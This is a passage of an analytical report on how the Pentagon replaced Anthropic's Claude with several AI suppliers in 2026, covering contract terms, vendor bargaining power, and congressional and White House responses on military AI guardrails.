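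On 27 April, Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon for classified work, and the Pentagon announced that it was adding Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash to the unclassified portal, according to Salcedo's *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (2026). The new models were only an upgrade, because Gemini had been on the portal since December.

On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements to put companies' AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* now lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is listed because it now includes xAI. Some early reports list only seven because the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours after the first announcement, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026).

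The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret information, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already under contract and others were still finalizing details. The announcement didn't say when any of the models would be available or what the Pentagon would pay for them.

Only some of the eight agreements were with companies that could offer the Pentagon a substitute for Claude. OpenAI, Google and xAI make leading models, but all three had already signed. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle are mainly useful here as cloud companies that run other firms' software, and NVIDIA is best known for chips. Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, had yet to release a model publicly by July, according to Warren (2026), a letter from Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren to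 Hegseth. On television that morning, Michael similarly distinguished between open-source suppliers, companies with proprietary models and "infrastructure companies".

The announcement gave the Pentagon more choice, particularly if the open-source models turn out to be good. The department can run such a model on its own machines and adapt it without asking the developer, so the developer would find it very hard to withdraw. But the number eight is a misleading measure of how quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude.

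### Whether Google and OpenAI replaced Anthropic

If Google and OpenAI replaced Anthropic, their models should have reached classified networks around the time of the break and taken over some of Claude's work. OpenAI fits this well. The Pentagon hurried its talks with OpenAI as it prepared for a possible break with Anthropic, and the two reached a deal on the day of the break. By September, staff were using ChatGPT on Maven, the Palantir platform that had relied on Claude. xAI fits just as well, because it reached its agreement in the same week and Maven's users also had Grok.

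Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". This is good evidence that both models were doing Claude's old work, but not that they did it better, since Michael had led the fight with Anthropic and gave no test results. The comparison may also have been unfair, because the Pentagon had little reason to update Claude while removing it.

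Google fits much less well as a replacement for Anthropic. Gemini was on the portal 80 days before the break, and Claude had never been on it, so Gemini didn't replace Claude there. Agent Designer ran on unclassified networks and couldn't take over Claude's classified work. Google didn't sign an agreement for classified networks until two months after the break, and Michael didn't mention Gemini when he described what Maven's users had switched to.

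However, Michael connected Google with the dispute in March, saying that the Pentagon was "moving on" and wanted Google on all of its networks. In his interview with Bloomberg about the new agents, he presented the unclassified launch as a first step. His remarks show that the Pentagon saw Google as part of its response to losing Claude, at least in the longer term. But the Pentagon could have launched the same agents on the same day even without the dispute.

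### Whether the Pentagon was already adding suppliers

Before the dispute, the Pentagon already had contracts and plans with several AI companies, including on networks where Claude had no role, which is consistent with it already diversifying its suppliers. In July 2025 it made awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). The dispute can't explain those awards, because the Pentagon made them about two months before it first asked Anthropic for "all lawful uses".

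When the portal opened in December, officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow Gemini, according to Vincent. ChatGPT and Grok were added, but the dispute kept Claude off. The Pentagon therefore ended the year with three suppliers on the portal instead of the planned four, all of them part of the plan before its break with Anthropic.

The record on classified networks is more mixed. DefenseScoop reported that Michael told the launch audience he wanted to bring models to "the higher classification levels". Google and OpenAI were already discussing classified work when the dispute became serious, but no second model maker had signed by mid-February. Then two signed within a week, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic. The Pentagon would probably have added both eventually, since it had wanted to, but the dispute made the slow talks urgent.

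Officials have since described diversification as the real aim. In September, Michael told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He asked what would have happened if the Pentagon had depended on Gemini or another model that then fell behind. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in April that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing" when he confirmed the classified deal with Google, according to TechRadar's *‘You don’t cook a Thanksgiving turkey in the microwave’*.

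The argument is sound, because the best model changes often and any company can have an outage or go out of business. But both men spoke after the break, when the Pentagon had an interest in presenting a disruptive change of supplier as good planning. Michael's December comments are better evidence, because he had no break to justify then.

Michael gave a slightly different account on the All-In podcast in March, describing the department's reliance on Anthropic as a shocking discovery that eventually led to the break (Ma, 2026). If that's right, fear of dependence caused both the quarrel and the search for other suppliers, so neither was simply the cause of the other. The shock is a little hard to understand, since the Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and knew which companies it had cleared.

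### Whether the Pentagon wanted identical terms from everyone

Hegseth's January memorandum required every AI contract to include the same "any lawful use" language. If equal treatment was the aim, the Pentagon should have refused any supplier that rejected the clause, given the others the same wording, and been willing to take Anthropic back if it signed.

The Pentagon seems to have insisted on the clause. In February, administration officials told Axios that Google and OpenAI would both have to accept "all lawful purposes". The War Department said all eight agreements of 1 May were for "lawful operational use". According to Axios, Anthropic was the only major AI lab without a deal by the end of April. It was also the only one known to have refused the clause.

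But OpenAI's contract gave it more control over its safeguards than Google's reportedly did. The Pentagon evidently treated one clause as essential and bargained over the rest.

OpenAI got exceptions of its own, which weakens the argument that an exception for Anthropic would have been unfair to other suppliers. But OpenAI's exceptions stayed closer to existing law than the ones Anthropic wanted.

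The Pentagon also kept trying to get Anthropic to sign. Michael was still sending drafts in March, after the designation. Officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections, according to a New York Times report that Warren cited. If they had only wanted to replace Claude, they wouldn't have needed Anthropic to change its mind. However, wanting common terms doesn't explain why the Pentagon needed so many suppliers, or why it had begun looking for them in 2025.

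### How more suppliers weakened each company's position

Anthropic had bargaining power in January 2026 because an office that lost Claude on a classified network had no similar model to replace it with. Michael said these systems "take a lot of work to integrate on" and that he couldn't easily turn on a few other models (Washington Technology, *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*, 2026). Anthropic's refusal therefore threatened months of disruption, even though the company had offered to help with a transition.

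By September, Maven's users could switch between ChatGPT and Grok. If OpenAI discovered that an office was using ChatGPT to track Americans and threatened to end its contract, the Pentagon could move the office to Grok. OpenAI would then lose the business without necessarily stopping the tracking. The threat might still work if it became public or if the office had built its procedures around ChatGPT, but it would be much weaker than one from a sole supplier.

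The order in which the companies signed also mattered. Once xAI had accepted the clause, OpenAI knew that the Pentagon had another supplier, and Google later negotiated knowing that both competitors had signed. In mid-February a senior official was confident that the remaining labs would agree, but people familiar with the talks told Axios that this was far from certain. If OpenAI and Google had both refused, the Pentagon would have had only Grok to replace Claude and might have had to compromise. Each company had to decide without knowing what the others would do, and each had reason to fear being left out.

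The Pentagon is also trying to make it easier to switch AI suppliers. In its May announcement, it promised to prevent "AI vendor lock", in which a customer can't leave a supplier without rebuilding its own systems. Rand Waldron, an Oracle vice president, told Nextgov/FCW that defense officials were asking cloud companies to make their services work together for this reason. "They want to replace Anthropic with four model providers," he said. Oracle sells cloud services to the department and benefits from this approach, but his account is consistent with what the department later did.

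Michael also used the new agreements as an argument against Anthropic. He called them a "counterstatement" in which the biggest technology companies declared their support for the military in "all lawful use cases". That probably overstates what the companies meant. Google, for instance, said it was proud to join "a broad consortium" of suppliers supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), but it also repeated its opposition to mass surveillance.

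Suppliers keep some bargaining power despite competition. Waldron expects different models to suit different jobs, such as writing code, managing supplies or choosing targets. A company whose model is clearly the best at one of these jobs could ask for conditions on that work, and the government's continued interest in Anthropic's Mythos suggests how valuable such a lead can be. For ordinary tasks, where several models are good enough, a company that insists on unusual limits will probably lose the work to one that doesn't.

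Much of this is normal and desirable in government purchasing. It protects soldiers from bad suppliers and taxpayers from overcharging. But it makes company contracts a poor way to limit surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the supplier with the fewest limits has an advantage. A law would apply to the Pentagon whichever model it used.

### What Congress did

Congress has been slow to write such a law. Axios reported in April that it was "far from passing military AI guardrails", although advocacy groups had begun to hear from more congressional offices. One group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons. It argued that a person with less than five seconds to decide would merely approve whatever the machine recommended. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but it would be easier to test than a phrase such as "appropriate human judgment".

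Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, tried to protect companies in Anthropic's position with an amendment to the Defense Production Act. It would have barred federal agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. One speaker objected that Congress hadn't yet worked out its general approach to AI and shouldn't do so through this amendment. The committee voted it down. Under the amendment, the Pentagon could still have bought from a more willing supplier.

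Warren wrote to Hegseth on 6 July asking for the full contracts with all eight companies. She asked whether their terms were identical and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them language that it hadn't offered Anthropic in February. She also asked whether OpenAI's wording had changed since then, how xAI's differed and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection. Complete answers would largely settle whether the Pentagon treated the companies equally.

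On the same day, Warren (2026) wrote to the heads of the seven companies other than OpenAI, which had already published part of its contract. She asked whether the agreements cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, whether they forbid use in immigration enforcement, and how much of the military's queries the companies' cleared staff can see. Both letters set a deadline of 20 July, but a senator writing alone can't compel an answer.

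The defense bill is a more practical route, because Congress passes one every year. The drafts for 2027 include provisions on autonomous weapons and on competition in AI purchasing, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The House draft gives the Pentagon a year to update its autonomous weapons policy and requires it to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate draft sets out a much more detailed policy but keeps the existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

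Neither draft provision on weapons would impose the ban Anthropic wanted. The House version would make it easier to find out who was responsible for an attack, but a commander could still authorize an autonomous weapon and accept responsibility for it. The provisions Basumallik and colleagues describe also don't cover AI analysis of purchased data about Americans, the issue that reportedly held up the last talks with Anthropic.

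An earlier law, the 2026 defense act, could eventually help the Pentagon compare its new suppliers. It requires a standard way to assess the AI models the department uses, but the Pentagon has until June 2027 to develop that standard and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. The Pentagon announced the eight classified agreements 13 months before the first deadline. It can run its own tests in the meantime, and Warren asked what those tests were.

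In a memorandum of 5 June, the president gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". Because the use of several suppliers is now a presidential order, the policy should outlast Michael's quarrel with Anthropic. The president also told Hegseth to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. OpenAI's contract cites the 2023 version of that directive, so any change could test OpenAI's claim that its contract fixed the rules in place.

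### Anthropic and the White House safety commitments

Anthropic continued to deal with the White House after losing its place at the Pentagon. On 3 December, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. These steps carry out voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

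The commitments concern how companies control their own AI, so they don't give Anthropic a way back onto military networks. According to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026), the government more often applies the label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. It would be unlikely to invite such a company to help carry out its AI safety program, so the commitments make Anthropic's designation look stranger.
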